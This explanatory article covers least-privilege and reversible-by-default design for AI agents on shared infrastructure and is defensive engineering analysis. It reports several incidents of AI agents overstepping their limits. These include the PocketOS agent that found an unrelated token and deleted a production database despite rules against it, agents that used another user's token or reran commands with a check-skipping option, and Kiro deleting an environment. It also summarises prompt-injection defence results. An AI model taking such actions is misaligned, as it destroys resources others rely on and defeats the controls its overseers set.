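# Least-privilege and reversible-by-default design for AI agents on shared infrastructure

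## How AI agents destroy shared resources by accident

Least-privilege and reversible-by-default design help keep AI agents from doing lasting damage to computer systems that many people depend on. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands to other software, often many in a row with nobody checking in between. Each command, known as a tool call, might read a file, start a program, or send a request to another company's servers. People now use agents on shared infrastructure, meaning the databases, code repositories, computing clusters and cloud accounts that whole teams use. Now and then, an agent that is trying to help deletes something nobody asked it to delete.

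A software company normally keeps more than one copy of its system. Programmers write and first test changes in development, test them a last time in staging, and then release them to production, the live system that holds real customers' data. All three often run in one account with a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers and disks, and a typed command looks much the same in each.

Credentials are the main thing keeping them apart. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is asking and so determines what the system will allow. A token is a long string of characters that works for any person, script or agent that has it. A service account is an identity that a company creates for a program instead of a person, with its own credentials and permissions. Agents do not always get one, and an agent on a programmer's laptop can often use whatever credentials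 the programmer has left on it.

Engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that one mistaken action could damage, given the permissions behind it. The size of the task doesn't affect it, so an agent correcting a spelling mistake with an administrator's token could damage anything that token allows it to change.

### The PocketOS deletion

On the afternoon of Friday, 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car-rental businesses. Nearly all public information about the agent's part in the incident comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post that the company's founder, Crane, published on X the next day.

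The agent was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. During a routine task in staging, it found that its login credentials didn't match what the system expected. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent needed a credential to delete the volume, so it searched for one and found a token in a file unrelated to its work. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains from the command line. He did not know that it also gave access to every other function of Railway's API, the interface programs use to send Railway instructions. The agent sent a single request with the token, the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway's servers did not require confirmation. By Crane's account, the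 volume held the production database and the deletion took nine seconds.

The backups seemed to be lost too, because Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself. Crane restored from the newest copy he could get, which was three months old. He spent Saturday helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, while people arrived at rental counters to collect cars and nobody had a record of their reservations.

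Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and called `volumeDelete`, which the API executed immediately. Their accounts differ on the token and the backups, and both differences affect the lessons to draw from the case.

Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively has full permissions and that no one can restrict one to a particular environment or resource. Abdelwahab, however, describes tokens limited to a single workspace, a single project, or one environment within a project, so a token confined to staging was available. Crane's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process made this the easiest kind to create. He does not list a token that can only change domains, which is what Crane thought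 he had. The tokens Abdelwahab lists differ in where they work, and he mentions finer-grained permissions only for outside apps that a user authorizes.

Crane believed that the backups no longer existed. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion cascaded to the backups in a way that made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" against fires and hardware failures. Crane had good reason for his belief, though. Railway's documentation page *Backups* states that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and that sentence was still there in December 2026.

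Railway recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, says Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday. He and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. That figure makes Railway's response look slightly faster than it was, since Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion. The post announcing the recovery, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), is dated Monday 27 April, perhaps only because of a time zone difference. PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days or slightly more.

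Many retellings give a different figure. For example, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-written entry in an international incident monitor, reports a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss" but omits the recovery. The 30 hours come from Crane's post, where he wrote that he had waited that long for Railway to tell him whether recovery was possible. By then, his customers were working again from the old backup, with three months of gaps.

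Crane also asked the agent to explain the deletion. In the reply that made the story famous, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This description of the error fits the facts, but it is weak evidence of what happened inside the model. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains that a language model produces such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation, and an angry customer's question makes an apology likely.

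### What had to go wrong together

A wrong guess by an agent is an everyday event. This one cost PocketOS its database because a whole row of other things held at the same moment:

1. The agent treated a failed login as something to get around, where a careful employee would have stopped to ask. Cursor's built-in instructions and Crane's own project rules both told it not to run destructive commands unasked.
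2. A working credential lay in a file that the agent could read.
3. The credential reached production, although the job was in staging.
4. It allowed the deletion of volumes, although Crane had made it for domains.
5. Nothing showed, before the command ran, that the volume held the live database.
6. No person had to approve the deletion.
7. The deletion took effect immediately. Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before erasing a volume, and the API did not (Railway has since given it the same delay).
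8. The backups that Crane could see disappeared along with the volume.

If almost any one of these factors had been absent, the Friday incident would have caused, at worst, an annoying hour. This is encouraging, because only the first concerns the model's judgment, and the others are ordinary engineering choices that somebody could have made differently beforehand. It also means that arguing over whether Cursor, Railway or Crane was "really" at fault misses most of what is useful about the case.

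The eighth condition was only half true, which is the only reason the data could be recovered, and luck played a part. A few weeks later another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the same kind of recovery in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after a command inside the database had destroyed its contents. According to the accepted reply on Railway's forum, the company's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume but not commands run inside an intact one. If the PocketOS agent had wiped the tables and left the volume alone, Crane might still be working from his three-month-old copy.

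### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes four causes of dangerous actions by agents such as Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In overeager behavior, the agent understands what the user wants but takes a step toward it that the user would not have approved, such as using a credential it happened to find. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect because it mistakes a shared resource for a test resource, or somebody else's branch for its own. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a file or web page and the agent follows them. The fourth cause is a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

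This section covers overeager actions and honest mistakes. It leaves out attacks and deliberate sabotage, which need defences designed against an opponent and have their own literature.

In the PocketOS deletion, the agent seems to have been both overeager and mistaken. It went far beyond its task when it hunted down a token and deleted a disk to fix a login problem, and, if its explanation can be trusted, it wrongly assumed that the disk belonged only to staging. These two problems need different remedies. Better instructions might restrain an overeager agent, but they do little about an honest mistake, because an agent that perfectly obeys a rule never to touch production will still delete a production disk that it mistakes for a staging one.

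### The same errors on a research cluster

AI laboratories use their own agents heavily, and Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents' misbehavior. Some entries involve a computing cluster, a large pool of machines that many researchers share. Each researcher submits jobs, some of which train models on hundreds of processors at a time, and one person's job may run beside another's.

In one entry, a user told the agent to "cancel my job." The agent listed the jobs on the cluster and tried to delete the one with the closest name, which could have been a colleague's. In another, a user asked for a cleanup of old branches, which are separate lines of changes in a code repository. A branch can exist on one programmer's machine (a local branch) or on the team's shared server (a remote branch). The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete, though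 the user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic reports that an agent did delete remote branches after misreading an instruction.

The log also records a case similar to the PocketOS token search. An agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files and environment variables, where programs keep their settings, for another token that might work. In another case, a check blocked a deployment, and the agent reran the command with an option that skips the check.

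Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest near miss. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the small bundles in which a cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. An action classifier, a second model that reviews each proposed command, blocked these commands before any of them ran. Anthropic does not explain what the user had asked for.

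Other examples come from the system cards, or safety reports, that Anthropic publishes with its models. The card for Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, describes an incident during internal use before release. The model needed to log in to the code-hosting site GitHub, found a misplaced token that it was aware belonged to a different user, and used it. On another occasion, it judged that a process it had started was broken and shut down every process its user had on the machine. When a researcher asked an early version of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results, it took down all similar evaluations belonging to all users. Anthropic notes that the model had been specifically warned to be careful about this.

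In several of these cases, the user did want something cancelled, deleted or ended, but the agent chose the wrong target, usually one that was too broad. Such errors are hard to prevent by restricting types of command. A rule against deleting jobs would also block the legitimate request, and a permission to delete jobs prevents the mistake only if it distinguishes whose jobs they are.

Accidental destruction has become less frequent as models have improved, but it has not disappeared. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview took reckless or destructive actions at a uniquely low rate, but that the consequences tended to be more dramatic when it did. The system card compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but can put clients in more danger because they hire the guide for harder climbs. People likewise give a more capable model broader access and watch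 it less. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the newer Mythos 5 also sometimes took destructive actions in service of a user's goals.

### How often it happens

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the security company Cyera, is the most ambitious attempt at a count. It draws on 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, gathered from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's trackers, safety research, the security press and online threads about production failures. Halamish and Tokarev used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out cases in which an agent had done the damage, and group them, and then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to companies. In 188 of them, an AI system caused harm with no outside attacker involved.

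There is no reason to doubt that the number reflects a real problem, but it is best treated as approximate. The categories in the report add up to 218 incidents, which matches neither 344 nor 188, and Halamish and Tokarev do not explain how the figures relate. The largest category, real-world damage, has 137 entries. Of these, 65 are deletions of data or code, the kind of event discussed here, while others involve stalled robotaxis and trading agents that lost money. The report also describes some PocketOS data as permanently lost, although Crane and Railway had both announced the recovery a month earlier. Cyera sells security software, which does not make its count wrong but does give it a reason to prefer a large one. Its later article on the subject, *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), belongs to a series that the company openly tied to the launch of its Agent Guardian product.

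Even a flawless list of incidents would not show how risky agents are. Calculating a rate also requires the number of sessions or actions in which something could have gone wrong, and no public collection of incidents includes it. The 188 harmful sessions would be about one in five hundred if agents worked through a hundred thousand sessions in those months, but about one in five hundred thousand if they worked through a hundred million. The trend is hard to interpret for the same reason. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public reports from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they connect with the spread of coding agents in companies. With more sessions, the number of reports could rise even as each session became safer.

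The number of incidents is also uncertain. When an agent deletes a colleague's branch and the colleague quickly restores it, the incident doesn't make the news, and companies have good reason not to disclose more serious ones. Halamish and Tokarev think they see only a fraction of the cases. But some entries rest on a single user's complaint, such as a GitHub report that Claude Code wiped much of a Windows drive while unattended for forty minutes.

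Companies that run agents have the session counts needed to calculate how often agents cause harm, but they have released only partial data. Anthropic reported figures for sessions in May and June 2026 that a safety system had already flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under its automated reviewer contained harm of production-level severity or worse that the user had not explicitly asked for. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they are not base rates for all sessions.

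When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos Preview, it found attempts to get around a restriction for the sake of a user's goal in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single stretches of model output). The rate per task must be higher, because a long task can involve a great many completions. The figure is also only a rough guide to accidental destruction, because it counts attempts to evade limits, many of which were ineffective. The same internal use produced a few dozen significant incidents of all kinds. So destructive accidents are probably rare per action, but common enough in total that an organization running many agents should expect one.

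### Limiting reach and keeping a way back

Two responses make sense without knowing how often these accidents happen, and neither requires the agent's judgment to improve. One is to limit what the agent can reach. Under least privilege, a person or program holds only the permissions its present task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. At PocketOS, the agent would have had access only to a token confined to staging, or to no token, and its mistaken action would have failed with an error message.

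The other response is to make the agent's actions recoverable. A system is reversible by default when ordinary changes and deletions can be undone without anyone having to arrange it beforehand. The 48-hour wait on deletions in Railway's dashboard is an example, but it didn't stop the agent because the API allowed the same deletion without the wait.

Least privilege and reversibility each cover some failures that the other doesn't. An agent asked to cancel a researcher's job needs permission to cancel that researcher's jobs, so if two have nearly the same name, permissions won't stop it from cancelling the wrong one. Being able to resume the job afterwards helps, but a training run that stops partway loses whatever it computed since it last saved its state, and undoing the cancellation can't recover that work. Other people's runs are better protected if the agent has no access to them in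 the first place.

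## Least privilege and scoped service accounts

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included least privilege among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and user should have only the privileges needed to complete the job, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025), Zhang, Su and colleagues state explicitly that a program should give up any extra privileges as soon as the action that needed them is over.

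Least privilege depends on another of the eight principles, complete mediation, which requires the system to check every attempt to use a resource, not just the first. An agent may log in once and then issue hundreds of commands, and a check at login can't reveal which of them will be destructive.

Few organizations come close to either ideal. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one analysis of cloud accounts that used only 1% of their permissions, and another that found excessive permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. The excess persists because most of the people and programs that hold it never use it. A backup script with too much access does the same thing every night and doesn't use the extra permissions. An agent chooses its next step as it goes, so its spare permissions are more dangerous.

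### What an agent holds and what it can cause

An agent may be able to do much more than the permissions listed on its account. Parkinson and colleagues use "effective authority" to mean every operation an agent can cause on any resource, directly or through a credential or tool it can reach. At PocketOS, nobody had decided that the agent should be able to delete volumes, but it found a token that let it do so.

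Tools can also give an agent more access than its task needs. A programmer who connects an agent to GitHub with an older type of access token can give it about 40 tools that work in every repository the programmer can access. Sixteen of them can make changes. Summarizing one repository's open issues takes two read-only tools. Microsoft warns that an agent's connections to mail, documents, support tickets and source code can each seem harmless alone, although together they allow actions that nobody approved.

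A program can have more authority than the person using it. Security researchers call it a confused deputy when it misuses authority that it holds on someone else's behalf. Norm Hardy named the problem in a 1988 article about a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing records were in a file in the same directory, and when a user told the compiler to put some output in that file, it overwrote them. The user had no permission to change the file, but the system checked only the compiler's permissions.

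Agents easily end up in the compiler's position. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user who requests a task, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. Suppose a support agent can restart any server in a company, and an employee who is allowed to restart only one asks it to restart "the test machine." If the agent picks the wrong server, the request still arrives with a valid credential.

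*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examines three frameworks for building AI agents. All three can limit which tools an agent has, but by default they don't check whether the user is allowed to make a particular call on a particular target.

### Why agents are harder to confine than programs

For an ordinary program, someone can work out the smallest set of permissions in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phone app. Its developer builds it for a fixed set of tasks and lists the permissions they require, and anyone with the code can check whether the app needs them. An agent has no such code to inspect. It receives a request in plain language and chooses its steps as it works, so nobody knows the right permissions until the user has stated the task, and sometimes not even then.

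In one example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, with no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should lose permission to write. Wiping the agent's memory and restarting it with a new policy would be safe, but the agent would forget what it had learned. If it keeps its memory, the system has to determine the new permissions while the agent still holds outside text that could mislead it.

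Many requests are also incomplete. Surapani and colleagues observe that "triage these tickets" expresses a goal and leaves the model to work out the operations. The available actions can change too, since an operator can add an email tool to a calendar agent without touching its code. According to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, companies usually handle this by choosing one fixed set of credentials at setup. The set covers every tool the agent's role might need, and the agent holds it during every task.

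### Five levels of access

A system can narrow an agent's access at five levels. For an agent that manages jobs on a shared cluster, they would work roughly like this:

- Visible tools: an agent that only reports on jobs never receives the tool for deleting them.
- The need for this call: an agent that has the deletion tool can't use it while it is answering a question about yesterday's results.
- Arguments: the agent can delete a particular job, or jobs of a particular owner, instead of any job it names.
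- Returned data: a request for a list of jobs returns only those that concern the task, so the agent never sees a colleague's job that it might confuse with its own.
- Delegation: when the agent hands part of its work to a second agent, or sub-agent, it passes on less access than it has.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes one way to handle delegation. Before the agent reads any files, a model predicts what access the whole task will require. The software turns this prediction into a limit, and a sub-agent can receive only access that falls within it.

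Hiding tools is the simplest of these measures, but limits on arguments matter more for wrong-target mistakes like those in Anthropic's log.

### Borrowed credentials and service accounts

A system can't apply any of these limits until it can identify who is acting. The quickest way to give an agent an identity is to run it where its operator has already logged in, so that it uses the operator's. The agent is then limited to the operator's permissions, but an experienced engineer may have accumulated many of these over years of different duties. The logs also record two actors under one name. Microsoft describes investigations that stall after a deletion because the logs show which tool the agent called but not who authorized it or under what role. Shutting the agent out is also awkward, because cancelling the credential locks out the engineer too.

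A service account gives the agent its own identity, and an administrator can add permissions to it starting from none. Microsoft recommends a dedicated account for each agent, with a named human owner and a written purpose. A dedicated account doesn't by itself keep the agent's access narrow. Conventional service accounts are for stable programs that use known resources, whereas an agent's needs change with every request.

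Giving one account to an agent that serves a whole team is also risky. The account needs enough access for every member, so the agent can become a confused deputy, using its access to do things for a member that the member isn't permitted to do. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* suggests passing the user's identity along with each request, so that the service can allow only actions that both the user and the agent are permitted to take. This seems better than relying on either identity alone, provided that every service along the way checks both.

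### Permissions on the account, the session and the token

An administrator can set permissions on an agent's account or on a single session, which covers one task. AWS recommends doing both. The account's role sets broad limits that stay the same across tasks, and a permissions boundary sets a maximum that holds even if someone later loosens the role. A session policy then narrows the role's permissions to what the current task requires. Even a careless session policy can't grant the agent permissions that its role lacks.

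The agent receives a short-lived token for each session. AWS recommends that these tokens last 15 to 60 minutes, after which they expire automatically. GitHub offers apps a similar token that lasts an hour and works only for named repositories and permissions. The service account itself can last for months, which makes it easier to track than a new identity for every task.

Expiry is a good defence against forgotten tokens such as the one at PocketOS, but it does much less to prevent mistakes during a session. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, well within the life of a 15-minute token. Better proof of identity doesn't prevent such mistakes either. One of the tokens tested in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) had a valid signature, a named task and an expiry time, but no restriction on actions or resources, so an agent with such a token could prove its identity and still delete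 the wrong database.

Even a well-chosen set of permissions tends to grow. When an agent runs into an access error, the easiest fix is to grant the missing permission. AWS lists this among the common mistakes because nobody revokes the permission afterwards. Microsoft describes the same growth when a team starts an agent with read access and later wants it to repair the problems it finds.

### The Kiro outage

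In mid-December 2025, a service that customers use to track their AWS spending went down in one region. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had contributed to the outage, and Amazon publicly disputed the story.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and that it decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment." The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

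Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI." It called the event extremely limited, said no customers had inquired about it, and argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default. Amazon later required peer review for production access.

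These accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. In its reply, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's description of the permissions supports Amazon's point about access controls. Together, the accounts describe a failure of least privilege in which an engineer had too much access and the agent inherited all of it. They conflict over a second outage, which the newspaper's sources linked to another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false."

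The two sides disagree about which cause is to blame for the outage. Amazon is right that tighter permissions could have stopped the deletion whoever ordered it. But if the newspaper's sources are right about what Kiro decided, the agent's choice also helped cause the outage, and it is hard to accept Amazon's claim that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. An engineer could have permission to delete a production environment for years without considering deletion as a way to fix a fault. In ToolPrivBench, a test of which tools agents choose, 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of scenarios.

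Neither description of the outage includes what the engineer had asked Kiro to do. If the job involved rebuilding part of the environment, even a carefully scoped service account would have needed some permission to delete, so least privilege might have made the outage smaller without preventing it.

### A policy for clearing finished jobs

A simple task shows how much a good policy can do. Suppose that six researchers share part of a cluster, and that an agent belonging to one of them, Ana, has launched forty experiments there under its own service account. Ana asks it to clear its own finished jobs. An administrator could attach this policy to the session:

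| Part of the policy | Setting |
|---|---|
| Allowed verbs | `list`, `get` and `delete`, for jobs only |
| Namespace | `vision-lab` |
| Ownership label | `delete` works only on jobs labelled `owner=ana-agent` |
| Expiry | 30 minutes after the session starts |

A verb is a type of operation, and a namespace is a named section of the cluster, in this case the one the six researchers share. When a job starts, the cluster's own software adds the ownership label, recording which account launched it. The agent can't relabel a colleague's job as its own because the policy doesn't include the verb `update`.

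In Kubernetes, the most widely used software for running clusters, the built-in roles can restrict access by verb and namespace but not by label, so the administrator would need a separate rule to check each deletion before the cluster carries it out. On AWS, permission conditions can refer to tags and times directly.

The policy has the following effect on some mistakes that the agent might make:

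| Mistake | Effect of the policy |
|---|---|
| The agent picks a colleague's job with a similar name | Blocks it, because the owner differs |
| It looks for more old jobs in another team's namespace | Blocks it |
| It tries to free space by deleting a shared disk | Blocks it, because the verbs cover only jobs |
| It resumes the cleanup the next day, from an old list | Blocks it, because the token has expired |
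| It deletes one of its own jobs that is still running | Permits it |
| It deletes a finished job before anyone has saved its logs | Permits it |
| It deletes all its finished jobs, though Ana wanted to keep the best one | Permits it |

The policy would have stopped the agent in Anthropic's log that targeted the job with the closest name. It doesn't protect running jobs because the administrator left out the word "finished," but adding a condition on job status would fix that. The lost logs are a harder problem because deleting a job can also delete its logs, so a permission that looks precise may cover something nobody had in mind. No policy could protect the best experiment unless Ana had told someone she wanted to keep it.

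If the agent had launched its experiments with Ana's credentials, the labels would show Ana as the owner, and the cluster couldn't distinguish the agent's jobs from her own. If her credentials were in a file on the same machine, the agent might find them and bypass the policy.

### Who writes the policy?

Writing this policy would take longer than clearing forty jobs by hand, and Ana's next request would need a different policy. Experiments on scoped permissions can avoid this problem by having the researchers supply the permitted actions and resources for each task, as in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*. A company with thousands of requests a day can't do that, and several research groups have proposed alternatives.

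In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) concentrate on enforcing permissions and deliberately leave the choice of permissions to others. An application arranges its resources as a tree, such as the years, months and days of a calendar, and each permission combines a place in the tree with an action. In one demonstration, an agent with permission to read June 2026 could not read July or add an event in June. Such limits would stop an agent from deleting other events to make room for a meeting, one of the mistakes Sharma and Grossman aim to prevent.

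AC4A lets the user set permissions by hand or approve a model's suggestions. Its YOLO mode grants whatever the model infers, which AC4A describes as not secure at all. AC4A presents two case studies and no error rates. It acknowledges that permissions last until somebody removes them. It also acknowledges that if an agent is given write access to a day so that it can edit one event, it can delete another event on that day.

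#### Policies written by a model

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses a language model to write the policy from the user's request. The rules cover both tools and their arguments, so a rule might allow the agent to send Slack messages only to the user. The model revises the rules as the agent learns more about the task. Since the model could get this wrong, a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) compares each new policy with the old one. The new policy takes effect automatically only if every call it allows was already allowed. Any expansion needs approval from a person or a preset rule.

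Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection, so their results are only indirect evidence about accidents. With Progent, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents still completed about as many ordinary tasks as without it. In these tests, Progent accepted every expansion automatically, which suggests that the model's policies were useful even without a person to check them. Only 6% of the updates in the AgentDojo tests were expansions, so a person would have had little to review.

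The remaining failures on ASB are more worrying for a shared cluster. Most involved a harmful tool with a name and description very similar to a useful one's, and a model that confuses the two might also write a policy for the wrong job. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can lead to a policy that allows too much. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that hostile text in a tool's output could lead the model to loosen the rules. Progent's approval step can catch this unless the approver accepts everything.

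#### Permissions calculated from a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, calculate the permissions instead. The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. MiniScope then looks at the service's existing scopes, the bundles of permissions that an app requests when a user connects it to, say, a Google account. It sets x_v to 1 if it selects scope v and to 0 if it doesn't, and minimizes the total

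Σ cost(v) · x_v

on the condition that the selected scopes cover every call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of different calls it allows. The calculation is necessary because scopes overlap: in Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 possible calls fall under more than one.

Language models were noticeably worse at finding the smallest set of permissions. On artificial requests for ten real applications, proprietary models found it 70–83% of the time and open-weight models 20–34%, though all the models dated from 2025 or earlier. MiniScope added only 1–6% to the running time. Zhu and colleagues also simulated three months of Gmail use, in which users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. They then applied their method to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services and found six that requested more permissions than they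 needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, could modify and delete messages although its interface advertised only reading.

MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions for the agent's plan, but the plan may be wrong. If the agent plans a needless deletion, MiniScope will request permission for it, and the user has to notice that it isn't needed. The scopes don't distinguish between targets, so an agent with permission to delete one message can delete any message. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether there is always a single best set of permissions. Two sets can have the same cost without either containing the other, so "least privilege" doesn't always identify one policy.

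#### The request as the permission

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, a system in which the user's request is itself the authorization. Each service receives the wording of the request, and a model translates it into the exact calls that the service should expect. If a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account, Chase expects one payment to Citi for a quarter of whatever balance Citi reports. Citi signs the reported balance so that the agent can't change it. If the balance is $400, Chase allows a payment of $100 but asks the user before allowing a payment of $101.

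In tests by Sharma and colleagues, PAuth stopped all 634 calls that departed from a set of 100 tasks. It also let all 100 tasks through without a question to the user, but only after the researchers had rewritten some of them to supply missing details. With the original wording, 71 tasks passed and the other 29 led to a question. The result with the original wording is probably the better guide to everyday use, since PAuth assumes that a request is unambiguous and that the user has reviewed it carefully.

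Ana's request is fairly precise, provided the cluster records who owns each job and whether it has finished. Even so, PAuth might not handle it well. It translates requests into a restricted programming language that has no loops, so it's not obvious how to express deleting however many jobs have finished.

#### Permissions with a price

Parkinson and colleagues assume that nobody can predict exactly what an agent will need. In their proposal, elastic least privilege, the agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can lease more within limits set by its owner. Each lease expires after a fixed time and uses up a budget while it lasts. Powerful permissions use up the budget faster, as do repeated requests and combinations that come close to a forbidden one. The agent can see these rates when it chooses its next step. Some permissions, such as deleting a repository, can never be leased.

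In one worked example, an agent has to fix a failing build. Read and write access together cost 12 units a minute, so requesting both at the start for 20 minutes would cost 240 units. The agent could instead read the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then request write access. Both permissions would then cost 14 units a minute, including a small surcharge for the second request, and the agent could finish in another six minutes. The total would be 93 units, and the agent would have write access for six minutes instead of 20.

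Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and have no experimental results. It is not yet known whether agents would take the prices into account. A budget also can't prevent harm that happens within seconds, so they recommend that an owner either forbid an agent's irreversible actions or require approval for each one.

Companies can combine a fixed policy with one that adapts to each task. Progent can apply an organization's permanent rules before the model's temporary ones, and the temporary rules can't restore anything that the permanent rules forbid. Noyan proposes a similar combination, with maximum permissions for each role and a classifier that narrows them for the task. On Ana's cluster, an administrator could write one permanent rule that the agent may delete only jobs with its own label. A model could then decide, for each request, whether the agent needs to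 delete anything, and a wrong decision would put only the agent's own jobs at risk.

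## Whether agents stay within limits they are only told about

The PocketOS agent was given written rules against unrequested destructive commands, but it ran one anyway. In 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, although its user had told it to change nothing. In both cases the limit was an instruction, which a model reads along with the rest of its input and might not follow. A permission doesn't depend on the model's compliance, because a separate system checks each request and refuses those outside the limit.

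*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes what a platform lets an agent do from what somebody has assigned it to do. An engineer who restarts another team's service without being asked has broken a rule, even if the system allowed it. Kanchi expects this gap to last because companies grant permissions by role and rarely change them, while assignments change by the hour. Task-level permission systems such as Progent are meant to narrow the gap. Without them, many of an agent's limits exist only as sentences in its prompt.

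Telling agents their limits without enforcing them would be acceptable if models reliably followed those limits. Enforcement takes effort to set up, and companies routinely trust employees with more access than a given job needs. Several experiments from 2026 test whether agents deserve the same trust.

### Choosing between ordinary and powerful tools

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built ToolPrivBench to test which tool an agent picks when several would work. It has 544 scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and infrastructure. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools. Three have ordinary permissions, and three have broader access or skip the usual checks. In one scenario, a user wants to raise a service's rate limit in staging from 100 to 500. The agent can use a tool that works only in staging or an administrator override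 that bypasses validation.

Each of the six tools can complete the task alone, so an agent never needs a powerful one. Two language models had to agree that each tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then discarded any scenario in which an ordinary tool fell short.

The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as "service unavailable," but a second call to the same tool succeeds. The powerful tools work the first time. Within five turns, the agent can retry, switch to another ordinary tool, use a powerful one or give up.

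Yang and colleagues report two measures. The over-privileged use rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses a powerful tool while it still has an ordinary one it hasn't tried. The exploration depth is the number of different ordinary tools it tries before its first powerful one, so a depth of zero means it went straight to a powerful tool. The eleven models had these over-privileged use rates:

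| Model | Over-privileged use rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% |

(The figures for GLM-5, Gemini, Grok and MiniMax are calculated from the paper's breakdown by type of risk.)

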